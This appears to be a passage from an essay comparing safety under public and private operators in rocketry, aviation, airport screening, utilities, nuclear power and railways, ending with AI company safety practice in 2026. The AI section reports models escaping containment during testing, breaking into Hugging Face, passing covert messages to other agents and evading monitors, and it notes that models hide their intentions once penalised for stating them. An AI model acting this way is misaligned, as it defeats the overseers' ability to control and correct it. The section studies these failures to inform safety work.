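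The new Atlas V and Delta IV rockets gradually replaced the Titan after 2002, which complicates the comparison. The Titan IV alone is a cleaner test, because the basic rocket and its builder stayed the same. By September 1999 it had failed in four of 28 flights, and its remaining 11 flights all succeeded. But even if the failure rate had not changed, there would have been about an 18 percent chance of 11 straight successes.

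The split contract can't have started the improvement, because the Air Force adopted it in the mid-2000s, several years into the run of successes. The restored reviews came first, and the Air Force had added some of them to the earlier fixed-price contracts. The split contract probably helped keep the reviews going when the expected commercial market for the new rockets failed to appear and the companies had few other customers to pay for their engineers.

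Boeing and Lockheed Martin merged their launch businesses in 2006 as United Launch Alliance (ULA). By 2014 the program's estimated total cost had reached about $70 billion. Most of the latest increase came from buying 60 more rockets, so the increase doesn't measure the cost of mission assurance. The government phased out the cost-plus payments around 2020, after SpaceX began competing for launches at fixed prices. Government engineers continued to check both companies' rockets, which suggests that the checks can continue after the contract designed to pay for them ends.

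The Space Force, which now buys these launches, varies its checks with the value of the satellite. Space Systems Command, its buying arm, says it treats the lowest tier much like a commercial launch and adds more government oversight at each higher tier. The most demanding missions stay in a separate group.

Recent booster malfunctions on ULA's new rocket, Vulcan, have tested the system. A booster nozzle malfunctioned on Vulcan's second flight, in 2024, but the rocket still reached orbit, and the Space Force certified it in March 2025. In February 2026 another booster malfunctioned while Vulcan was carrying Space Force satellites, and the rest of the rocket again compensated. This time the Space Force was more cautious, and by October it had moved six launches to SpaceX, according to SatNews' *Space Force Reassigns Six National Security Launches to SpaceX Amid Vulcan Grounding* (2026).

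On 15 November 2026 Vulcan failed to deliver 40 internet satellites for Amazon. Marcia Smith reports in *Vulcan's Return-to-Flight Fails* (2026) that this was the first total failure in ULA's history. All the boosters appeared to work, so the cause may be unrelated to the earlier malfunctions. The failure does not count against the record for national security launches, because the customer was private. But that record counted the 2024 and February 2026 flights as plain successes, so it gave little warning of the failure. The Space Force's decision to move launches elsewhere shows how mission assurance works more clearly than the record does, because the Space Force acted on an anomaly before it had lost a satellite.

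### Air mail under the Post Office and the airlines

The US Post Office took over air mail from the Army in August 1918 and hired its own civilian pilots. More than 30 of them died over the next nine years. Otto Praeger, the official in charge, expected pilots to fly on schedule in almost any weather. In July 1919 he dismissed two who had refused to take off in fog near New York, and the others went on strike. They won a form of protected dissent, which the Post Office, a state employer, had resisted. Under the settlement, a manager who wanted a reluctant pilot to fly had to go up first to test the weather.

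The service then became much safer. The Post Office inspected and overhauled its aircraft more carefully, set up radio stations to report the weather, and from 1923 built a chain of beacons so pilots could follow the route at night. One person died for about every 115,000 miles flown in 1919, compared with one for about 2.5 million miles in 1926. These rates are based on about four deaths in 1919 and one in 1926, so the true improvement could have been much smaller or larger.

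A 1925 law allowed the Post Office to pay private companies to carry the mail, and by September 1927 they had taken over all its routes. The companies hired many of the Post Office's pilots and bought some of its aircraft. The Department of Commerce took over the navigation beacons, and under a 1926 law it had also begun to license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. Because the transfer to private firms coincided with the arrival of a safety regulator, it is impossible to separate the two effects using the accident record alone.

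Federal money continued to shape what the airlines bought. A 1930 law based mail payments on the space available for mail instead of its weight, and allowed extra payment for features such as radio and multi-engine aircraft. By the early 1930s the main airlines had radios, pilots trained to fly on instruments, and some of the best transport aircraft in the world. They flew several million miles for each fatal accident.

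### The Army takes over the mail in 1934

In February 1934 President Franklin Roosevelt cancelled the airlines' mail contracts after a Senate inquiry alleged that the previous administration had divided them unfairly. Benjamin Foulois, head of the Army Air Corps, had told the Post Office that his pilots could take over within about ten days. They began flying the mail on 19 February, during one of the worst winters in years.

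The Air Corps had few pilots with the skills the job needed most. More than half of the roughly 260 pilots it first assigned were junior reserve officers with less than two years' experience. Only 31 had flown 50 hours at night, and only two had flown 50 hours on instruments, which pilots need when they can't see the horizon. The Army owned hundreds of these instruments but had installed few of them in its aircraft. Most of its radios worked only over short distances, and many of the aircraft had open cockpits.

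By the usual count, the Army's mail operation had 66 serious accidents and 13 deaths before it ended at the start of June. Three of the men died while preparing for it. The Army flew about 1.6 million miles with the mail and completed roughly two-thirds of its scheduled flights. That is about one death for every 120,000 miles, close to the Post Office's rate in 1919. The comparison is a little unfair to the Army because the deaths include those on training and positioning flights, whose miles are probably missing from the total.

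Flying the mail was much more dangerous than the Army's ordinary flying. Foulois's defenders could point out that 13 deaths in under four months was not unusual for the Air Corps, which already lost around 50 people a year in flying accidents. But those 50 deaths came from several hundred thousand hours of flying, while the mail took only about 13,000. The difference in risk remains large even allowing for the missing training hours.

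After four men died on 9 March, Roosevelt told the Army to fly only when conditions were safe, and Foulois stopped the flights for about a week. The Army resumed with fewer routes, better-equipped aircraft and stricter weather limits. Most of the deaths had happened before the pause, but spring had also arrived, so the improvement can't be credited entirely to the new rules.

The Army had helped to develop instrument flying. In 1929 one of its officers, James Doolittle, made the first complete flight on instruments alone, from takeoff to landing. But Army pilots had little practice at it because they flew mostly in daylight and good weather, while the airlines needed the skill every day and made it routine. Lack of practice explains the Army's poor results better than state ownership does, since the Post Office's pilots had also been government employees. The short notice also mattered. An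 airline given ten days to take over the Army's bombing missions would presumably have done badly too.

The Army learned quickly from the embarrassment and bought its first Link trainers, early flight simulators for practising instrument flying, the same year. An official board under Newton Baker, a former secretary of war, called for more training at night and in bad weather. The airlines won back the mail through competitive bidding, under a law that also forced them to separate from aircraft manufacturers. They had learned how much they depended on a single customer, and over the next few years they came to rely more on passengers.

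### Airport screening after September 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American airlines were responsible for screening passengers and hired security companies to do it, often choosing the cheapest. The FAA set the rules and could impose fines. GAO reported in 2000 that screeners at 19 large airports had an average annual turnover of 126 percent, with 416 percent at one airport. Many earned less than they could at an airport fast-food restaurant. In 1987 tests, screeners missed about 20 percent of the dangerous objects that inspectors tried to carry through, and they did worse in later tests with more realistic objects.

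Congress gave airport security screening to a new federal agency, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), in November 2001. Within a year the agency had hired more than 50,000 people. The law also required a trial in which five airports, including San Francisco and Kansas City, kept private screeners under TSA supervision. Other airports could apply to use contractors from late 2004, but only about 20 of more than 400 have done so.

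The private companies in this program have little freedom. TSA supplies the equipment, writes the procedures and supervises the checkpoints, and the companies must offer at least the same pay and benefits as the government. The program is therefore a fair test of whether the employer matters when the rules are the same, but it provides much less evidence about private companies that make their own decisions, as the airlines' contractors did before 2001.

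The audits found no consistent difference between federal and private screeners. In 2004 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, Clark Kent Ervin, told Congress that the two groups performed about the same, "which is to say, equally poorly". A consultant's study for TSA that year found that airports with private screeners did as well as those with federal screeners or better. GAO compared results for 2009 to 2011 and found some airports with private screeners slightly above the national average and others slightly below. It warned that the differences might have nothing to do with who employed the screeners.

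One set of undercover tests did show a large gap between private and federal screeners. According to results that *USA Today* obtained in 2007, screeners missed about 75 percent of simulated bombs and bomb parts in Los Angeles, 60 percent in Chicago and 20 percent in San Francisco, the only one of the three airports that used a private company. Each airport had 70 or more tests, so the difference is too large to be due to luck. But San Francisco's screeners also faced frequent practice tests, which federal screeners could have been given as well.

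There is also reason to be careful with San Francisco's results. The inspector general found in 2006 that TSA employees and the contractor's staff there had cheated on earlier undercover tests, in 2003 and 2004. They had followed the testers on security cameras and warned the screeners that they were coming.

Cost comparisons were just as unsettled. TSA first calculated that private screening cost about 17 percent more than its own. GAO objected that TSA had left out some government costs, such as retirement benefits and insurance, and a revised estimate put the difference at 3 percent.

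Screeners' jobs changed so much after 2001 that a before-and-after comparison is little help in judging the effect of ownership. Pay rose sharply, background checks became stricter, and classroom training increased from about 12 hours to 40. Airlines also strengthened cockpit doors, and passengers became far more likely to fight a hijacker, so the absence of another attack like the one in 2001 can't show that federal screeners are better.

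San Francisco's airport had tried some of these changes while private firms still did all the screening. In 2000 it set higher pay and training standards for those firms. Michael Reich, Peter Hall and Ken Jacobs, of the University of California, Berkeley, found that annual turnover among screeners fell from about 95 percent to 19 percent as their pay rose from around $6.50 an hour to $10. The weakening local economy may have kept some people in their jobs, but most of the drop probably came from the new standards.

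Federal employment did not solve the detection problem either. In 2015, undercover testers from the inspector general's office got banned items past TSA's checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, according to results leaked to ABC News. That figure is not directly comparable with the 20 percent from 1987, because the earlier tests used objects that were much easier to spot.

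## Statistics on public and private operators, and surveys of their staff

Histories like the air mail's involve only a few operators, so one bad winter can change the result. Regulators keep records on thousands of public and private operators that do the same work, which makes luck less of a problem. But disasters are too rare to compare, so these records mostly cover broken rules and minor mishaps.

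### How often public facilities break the rules

In the United States, government agencies run many power plants, hospitals and waterworks under the same environmental laws as private firms. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares how well the two groups obey those laws.

They expected the firms to do better, partly because a public manager who needs new equipment has to persuade politicians to pay for it, while a private utility can usually pass the cost on to customers. Regulators also have less power over agencies. Fining a city takes money from the people the regulator is supposed to protect, and the Environmental Protection Agency can't put the Navy out of business. Agencies can also appeal to political allies. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, lost a series of court decisions over its Tellico Dam and then got Congress to exempt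 the dam from the law. In 1977 the political scientists James Wilson and Patricia Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible".

Konisky and Teodoro compared public and private facilities, adjusting for factors such as size, state, year, local poverty and earlier violations. Their sample covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013.

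| What they counted | Extra under public ownership | Increase relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a power plant or hospital breaks clean-air rules in a year | 1 percentage point | 9% |
| Chance that it becomes a high-priority violator | 1 percentage point | 20% |
| Health violations per water utility per year | 0.02 | 14% |
| Monitoring violations per water utility per year | 0.18 | 29% |

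Monitoring violations, such as skipped water tests and late reports, are probably the fairest measure of a utility's management, since a polluted river alone can put a utility over a health limit.

The evidence that regulators go easier on public facilities is weaker. One study found that public power plants and hospitals that broke clean-air rules were about 20 percent less likely to be fined than private ones. But it found no statistically significant difference in whether regulators imposed any penalty on these facilities, or in whether they took formal action against water utilities.

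The main weakness is that the study compares different facilities, few of which changed owner. A public hospital may have older boilers because it is the last resort for poor patients. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of large air polluter, the gap in compliance was no longer significant. They attributed this to the variety of facilities, which is plausible, but it means the result may not extend far beyond power plants, hospitals and water utilities. Konisky said that privatisation "could be a solution, but it has to be put in context", according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015). He also suggested giving public agencies more help and stronger incentives.

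### Water systems before and after a sale

Studying the same water systems before and after a sale avoids much of this problem. In *Privatization and Quality*, Sorensen Montoya (2024) identified 49 town water systems in Illinois, Indiana, Missouri and Pennsylvania that private companies bought between 2001 and 2022. She compared how each one changed with how similar systems that stayed public changed over the same years.

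After a sale, a water system had about 1.4 fewer violations a year, and 1.1 of that drop was in monitoring and reporting. The fall in health violations was small and disappeared in some versions of the analysis. But laboratory results improved, with an index of regulated contaminants falling by 20 percent and an index of the most immediately dangerous ones by 30 percent. These results matter because a company could reduce its violation count just by filing paperwork on time, or could hide bad water by skipping tests.

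The estimated drop is larger than the average system's 1.17 violations a year. The systems that were sold must therefore have had more violations than average, or been about to, and some might have recovered under any new management. That possibility is less of a concern because their violations before the sale did not follow a noticeably different trend from those of the other systems.

These companies also differed from the private owner in Hart and colleagues' model, who keeps every dollar saved. State commissions set their prices and let them earn a return on their investments, so a new treatment plant could raise their profits. Customers may pay for the improvement. In Pennsylvania, 4,000 gallons a month cost an average of $62.62 from a private system and $35.77 from a public one in 2020, though few of the systems compared had changed owners.

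Other researchers have found the opposite. *Can Private Water Companies Deliver Quality?*, a short summary of research on American water systems, used much the same method and reports a preliminary finding that privatisation lowers compliance and a return to public ownership raises it slightly. System size may explain the disagreement. *Not a Drop to Drink?* (2018), using data on 168,823 systems, found that compliance improves faster with size among private systems than among public ones, perhaps because big companies attract more public attention. A study that includes many tiny private systems could therefore reach a different answer from one about sales to large companies.

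### American reactors in competitive markets

Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that compete to sell electricity. Most of the sellers were already private, so these sales show what happens when a private operator loses its guaranteed prices, not when the state gives up control.

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, used a method called difference-in-differences to compare the sold reactors with the unsold ones before and after the sales. For example, if emergency shutdowns had fallen from 10 to 6 a year at the sold plants and from 10 to 7 at the others, the estimated effect of the sale would be the extra fall of one. Whatever made all reactors safer would account for the other three.

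Hausman measured unplanned shutdowns and similar events, fires, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and workers' exposure to radiation. All improved at the sold plants, although the estimates were imprecise because such events are uncommon. The plants also produced much more electricity. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) attributes both results to the profits at stake. A competitive plant loses a lot of money every day it is shut, so its owner has a reason to prevent the faults that shut it, whereas a utility with guaranteed prices could often recover its costs anyway.

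The improvement may be smaller than it first appeared. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they saw as errors in the data and method for unplanned shutdowns. The effect shrank, and it was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. A result that depends on two years is weak evidence that competition made reactors safer. But Lei and Tsai did not find that competition made reactors more dangerous, which was the original fear.

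Neither study could measure the risk of a meltdown. If 50 reactors each had a 1 in 20,000 chance of a meltdown per year, the chance of seeing none in ten years would be 97.5 percent. If new owners doubled the risk, the chance of seeing none would still be about 95 percent, so the record would almost certainly look the same.

Shutdowns and fires are useful proxies for the risk of disaster only if they rise and fall with it, and sometimes they don't. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The regulator's performance indicators for the plant had been good. Shutting down early to look for the damage would have cost the owner money, so the financial incentive to prevent ordinary breakdowns can also discourage precautionary inspections.

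Hausman also warns that the result depends on a regulator strong enough to close an unsafe plant, and may not hold for an owner about to close its plant anyway.

### British reactors after privatisation

The British government's 1996 sale of its newer reactors, as the company British Energy, is a closer test of a move out of state hands. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*, a 2001 study by outside researchers, examined that sale along with deregulation of American airlines and railways. It drew on interviews, published research and the British regulator's safety audits.

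The researchers concluded that a competitive industry can keep a reasonable safety record, especially where safety also helps productivity. But they found harmful effects in all three industries, most notably from financial pressure, clashes of safety culture after mergers, heavier use of contractors, and job cuts, particularly when the changes were large and fast. In one example, reported by Nuclear Engineering International, British inspectors warned in a draft report that Sizewell B, the country's newest reactor, might end up with too few staff to deal with a severe accident. Counting past accidents would not have revealed this risk, because the missing staff would be needed only in an emergency.

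### British railways and the Hatfield derailment

From April 1994 the British government divided British Rail into about 100 organisations and privatised them. One company, Railtrack, took over the track and signals, and other companies ran the trains.

*Rail safety and rail privatisation in Britain*, by Andrew Evans of Imperial College London, covers almost all fatal railway accidents from 1967 to 2003. Accidents per kilometre had been falling for decades under British Rail. To avoid crediting privatisation with that decline, Evans extended British Rail's trends past 1993 and compared the private railway's record with them. The private railway did better for most types of accident. About 150 people probably survived who would have died if the old trends had continued, according to BBC News' *Rail 'safer' after privatisation* (2007).

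The figure of 150 depends heavily on the trend. For example, a railway with 50 deaths a year would expect about 425 over the next decade if deaths fell by 3 percent a year, and about 361 if they fell by 6 percent. An error of three percentage points in the trend could therefore change the estimate of lives saved by about 60. Evans had 27 years of data to estimate the trend from, but nobody can know whether British Rail would have kept to it.

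The rail writer Christian Wolmar objected that privatisation had contributed to crashes, including the one at Hatfield, north of London, where a rail broke under an express train in October 2000 and four people died. Railtrack and its maintenance contractor had known for months that the rail was cracked. Railtrack had contracted out its maintenance and kept too little engineering knowledge to judge the state of the track independently. It could not say how many other rails were in the same condition, so it slowed trains across the network while it found out.

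Campaigners' lists of crashes under private operators leave out the accidents that British Rail had, such as the 1988 collision at Clapham Junction, which killed 35 people. Bring Back British Rail's *Rail Privatisation* (2015), which argues for public ownership, lists the 1997 collision at Southall, which killed seven. The express train in that crash had a defective warning system.

In *Privatizing Rail, Avoiding the Pitfalls*, a paper for an American pro-market think tank, Murray blames the government for breaking up the railway and interfering with it afterwards. The Hatfield derailment partly supports the complaint about fragmentation. The derailment is harder to blame on regulators, because Railtrack already knew about the fault and had failed to manage it.

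Wolmar and Evans can both be right, since dividing responsibility for the track may have caused the Hatfield crash even as other types of accident became less common. It would still be unclear whether a unified private railway, or a better-funded public one, would have been safer than the railway was before or after privatisation.

The later record doesn't settle the argument about ownership. Railtrack collapsed in 2001. Network Rail, a company without shareholders, replaced it in 2002 and soon took maintenance back from contractors. Official statisticians have counted Network Rail as part of the public sector since 2014. The government had already taken over several passenger train companies when it began transferring the rest to public ownership in 2025. Evans (2020), in *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways*, reports twelve consecutive calendar years without a fatal collision,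 derailment or overrun. During those years private companies ran most of the trains but not the track. By the end of 2003 the railway had also fitted a system that automatically brakes many trains about to pass a red signal. That system would probably have saved lives under any owner.

Luck affected even that record. Evans estimated the 2019 rate at 0.17 fatal accidents a year. If that rate stayed constant, a railway would have about a 13 percent chance of going twelve years without a fatal accident. Three months after he published the figure, a train derailed near Stonehaven in Scotland and three people died. His earlier paper, *Fatal train accidents on Britain's mainline railways*, analysed the years from 1967 to 1997, but before it appeared, a collision at Ladbroke Grove in London killed 31 people and he had to raise his estimates.

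Other countries' experience is similar to Britain's, though the evidence is limited. The OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010) looked at Australia, Canada, the United States, Japan and the European Union as well as Britain, and found no sign that restructuring had made railways less safe. Evans wrote that review too, so it is not an independent check on his British results. He found few studies, and most governments had spent substantially more on safety regulation when they restructured, so the studies show what happened when privatisation came with stronger oversight.

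A good average safety record can hide a poor safety culture at one company. Japan's railways were very safe on average, but in April 2005 a commuter train took a curve too fast at Amagasaki, near Osaka, and 107 people died, including the driver. It was the country's largest rail accident since the railways were privatised in 1987. The driver was running about 90 seconds late, and the company was known for punishing drivers' honest mistakes with humiliating retraining, which is the opposite of reporting without blame.

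### Air traffic control companies

Since the late 1980s, many governments have moved air traffic control out of their transport ministries and into companies. New Zealand and Germany kept full ownership of theirs. Canada sold its system to Nav Canada, a nonprofit company, in 1996, and Britain sold part of its system to a group of airlines in 2001.

In 2005 GAO studied five air traffic control companies, in Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany and New Zealand, and found no sign that safety had got worse. Studies of this kind usually count "losses of separation", when two aircraft come closer than the rules allow. Countries define these differently, and better radar software finds more of them, so the counts work better for following one country over time than for ranking several. The studies also lack a good comparison group, because every controller in a country normally changes employer on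 the same day.

The change usually also took the running of air traffic control away from the ministry that regulated it, which could improve safety by itself. The FAA still does both jobs, and the Potomac collision showed how dangerous that can be.

A company structure does not prevent the old failures. In July 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people, while under the control of Skyguide, a company owned almost entirely by the Swiss state. One controller was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of the warning system and the main telephone lines. German investigators found that Skyguide's managers had tolerated the night-time staffing for years. Vaughan described a similar pattern at NASA. The problem would not have appeared in the statistics before the collision.

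### Asking staff about safety

If accidents are too rare for useful statistics, researchers can survey staff instead. These surveys measure safety climate, which is how staff see safety at one moment. Safety climate is related to safety culture, but people may describe their workplace differently from how they behave in it.

After the loss of Columbia, NASA hired a consulting firm, Behavioral Science Technology, to survey its staff. The firm reported in 2004 that NASA scored well on teamwork compared with other organisations. The agency's lowest scores were for how well people could raise problems with managers and whether they felt the agency supported them. Staff believed strongly in safety, but many were uncomfortable raising concerns. When the firm repeated the survey in parts of NASA later that year, the scores had improved. But the firm was measuring the success of its own program,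 and staff knew which answers NASA hoped to hear.

*Differences in Safety Climate between Hospital Personnel and Naval Aviators* (Gaba et al., 2003) compared answers to 23 similar questions from staff at 15 hospitals and aviators from 226 Navy squadrons. The researchers decided in advance which answers to each question suggested a poor safety climate. Aviators gave such answers 5.6 percent of the time and hospital staff 17.5 percent. In the most dangerous parts of a hospital, such as operating rooms, the figure was 20.9 percent. A later comparison by some of the same researchers found that naval commanders saw safety much as their aviators did, whereas hospital managers were more optimistic than their staff.

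The result supports the high-reliability school's view that some military units have built unusually strong safety habits, but it does not show that public rather than private ownership explains them. The two groups also differ in training, rank and personal danger, since pilots, unlike surgeons, usually die in the accidents they are trying to prevent. Naval officers may also be more reluctant to criticise their commanders, even anonymously.

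### Do better scores mean fewer accidents?

*Exploring the Relationship between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compares safety culture scores with records of plant performance. The scores come from a survey of about 2,900 people at 63 nuclear sites, almost all the sites in the country. Plants with better scores tended to do better on several measures, but the correlations were mostly modest.

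With 63 sites, a correlation has to reach about 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one), to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.2, a study of this size would miss it about two times in three. Researchers who compare many survey scores with many measures of performance will also find some correlations by chance. All 63 sites had the same regulator and belonged to the same industry safety body, so the survey could not include a very bad culture of the kind INSAG found in the Soviet Union.

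It is also hard to tell whether low survey scores come before a poor safety record or result from it. Staff at a plant that has just had an embarrassing shutdown may rate its culture lower because of the shutdown. A regulator who has heard that morale is poor may inspect more closely and find more violations. Counts of incident reports are an unreliable measure too, because honest reporting raises them. A convincing study would survey staff first and then wait years for enough accidents, by which time many of the staff and managers would have left.

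Surveys of the same workforce before and after a change of owner would be more useful, but they are very rare. A seller has little reason to record problems that could lower the price, and a buyer often brings its own questionnaire. The staff with the strongest objections may leave after a sale. Those who stay may worry about their jobs, which could lower scores for a year or two regardless of any change in safety. NASA's 2004 survey came eight years after the shuttle contract with United Space Alliance, so there was no score from before the contract to compare it with.

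### Where the numbers and the inquiries disagree

Both the statistics and the accident inquiries indicate that state ownership does not protect safety by itself. Konisky and Teodoro's explanation, that public managers struggle to get money for compliance, fits the Army helicopter units, which were ordered to analyse flight data but had no funds to do it. The surveys are also consistent with the inquiries. NASA staff in 2004 and the Boeing employees who spoke to the expert panel two decades later had similar trouble raising concerns, although NASA is a state agency and Boeing is a commercial firm.

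Accident inquiries and industry statistics lead to different conclusions about cost-cutting and reorganisation. Inquiries into Columbia, the Nimrod and the 737 MAX all found that these had weakened safety, yet the average safety record of reactors and railways held steady or improved through similar upheavals. This is partly because inquiries leave out the organisations that coped with such changes.

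The kind of danger probably matters more. A broken pump or a late train immediately costs a private owner money, so its profits depend on preventing many of the small failures recorded in the statistics. A cracked rail that has not yet broken, or an emergency crew that is one person short, costs nothing until there is an accident. Inquiries keep finding hazards of this second kind, which an owner can neglect for years without any change in the statistics.

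## Safety practices at AI companies and the government's part in them

AI companies don't have decades of accident figures like those for reactors and railways. But in 2026 their models repeatedly got past controls during training and testing, which put several safety practices under pressure. The best-documented incidents happened at OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude.

### Two escapes at OpenAI

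In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. The models, working as agents that could take actions with software tools, got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the agents used an internal service from which OpenAI's programmers fetched software components. They reached the internet through it and wrote files to it to leave messages for other agents they were supposed to be separated from.

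On 20 September a research model still in training found a gap in the system that looks up internet addresses and used the gap to send a question to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, as TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports.

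OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It has since built a central system, called the Control Room, that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The models' output also stops if the Control Room breaks down. If the person who acknowledged the September alarm had been able to order a halt at once, the run would have ended after about 19 minutes instead of 2 hours and 48 minutes. Almost all of those 19 minutes would have been spent noticing the problem, so detecting problems sooner would now help more than halting models faster.

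### Reviews before each stage, and pauses

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model has to pass a safety review, covering both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
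| Use by staff | The internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code | The model's own training, automatic filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever its users connect it to | The same training and filters, and investigation of misuse afterwards |

These reviews resemble the Air Force's fixed series of checks before a launch. But a rocket poses little danger until someone fuels it, while both of OpenAI's escapes happened when the models involved were still far from release, so the company now also reviews models before its own staff use them.

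The pauses are better evidence than the document that safety concerns can stop work at OpenAI. In August it had already halted some training of an upcoming model, Astra, for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons: the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra might have reached the company's highest category of cyber risk. Delay was expensive because OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). No regulator had ordered either pause, but each came only after a model had got out.

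Anthropic did not pause in August, saying that a pause would not be necessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. In October it took the narrower step of suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations, after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. An outsider can't tell from this whether Anthropic had better safeguards than OpenAI or a higher tolerance for risk.

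### Written safety arguments

AI companies have openly borrowed the safety case from older industries. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and accepts that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

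One difficulty is that the failures are linked. OpenAI relies on four layers: training the model to behave as intended (alignment), isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. Suppose each layer fails 1 percent of the time. If the failures were independent, all four would fail together once in 100 million cases, which is the kind of multiplication that aircraft engineers use. But a capable model that has learned to work against its developers may also try to defeat the other three layers. If each of those then failed half the time, the combined chance would be

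0.01 × 0.5³ = 0.00125, or 1 in 800.

Both sets of numbers are invented. Nobody has measured how much one failure raises the chance of the others, and a safety case for a frontier model depends heavily on that figure.

Anthropic publishes risk reports and has let outsiders criticise them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 report on AI speeding up AI research. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and METR thought the survey's sample size and questions made it weak evidence. This outside review compares well with that of the Nimrod's safety case, where the independent adviser supported the sign-off without checking the work properly. Anthropic gave METR more access after the unfavourable review.

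### Tests that the model may recognise

Before OpenAI lets its staff use a new model for ordinary work, it tests the model for specific failures, such as bypassing security restrictions. It also replays records of real sessions with its coding tool, Codex, to see how the new model would have behaved. The replays probably come closest to qualification testing, because they reproduce the conditions of use.

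Unlike a rocket valve, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) notes that Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of being tested affects what they do. A test that finds no problems is therefore weaker evidence for a model than for a valve, and companies have to rely more on monitoring models in use, much as airlines analyse data from ordinary flights.

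Outsiders have tested OpenAI's monitoring too. Two researchers, from METR and the research group Redwood Research, spent three weeks trying to get around it. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes several ways an agent could have avoided notice. When the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring any reinforcement learning runs, even though a model's habits form during them. OpenAI says it now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

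Much of this monitoring depends on models writing out their reasoning before they act. A model that writes that it intends to cheat is easier to catch than one that cheats silently. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalising a model for such statements could teach it to stop making them but keep cheating. Blaming people for incidents similarly discourages them from reporting them.

### Advice that leaders can reject

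OpenAI has published no arrangement that amounts to the kind of technical authority the Columbia board wanted. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The people who decide are therefore also responsible for revenue and release dates. OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

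Experienced safety staff have also left. Axios lists four recent departures from OpenAI, including the head of safety systems and two former leaders of other safety teams. People leave jobs for many reasons, but it takes time to replace someone who knows which warnings the company has already received.

In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. Neither company disputed that the fear exists. What the report implies about dissent is less clear, since employees may talk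 to a journalist because nobody inside will listen, or because they work somewhere that tolerates argument.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026) reports both sides of the dispute for the Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the three had disclosed.

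Korbak said he was told he had been fired for how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI models easy to monitor. According to a letter from the three to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also warned that the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

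The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI needs to protect secrets, some of which could help attackers, and an employee can break a disclosure rule with good intentions. But a company that wanted to silence critics could give the same explanation, and OpenAI has not published anything that would let an outsider tell the difference.

Colleagues who saw a researcher lose his job after talking to the investigators now have a reason to say less to them, perhaps regardless of who is right. Aviation reduces this fear by letting pilots read, before they report to NASA, which violations the promise of protection covers. A similar rule for AI companies would specify what employees may tell an outside investigator and protect anyone who kept to it.

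### Outside assessors on company premises

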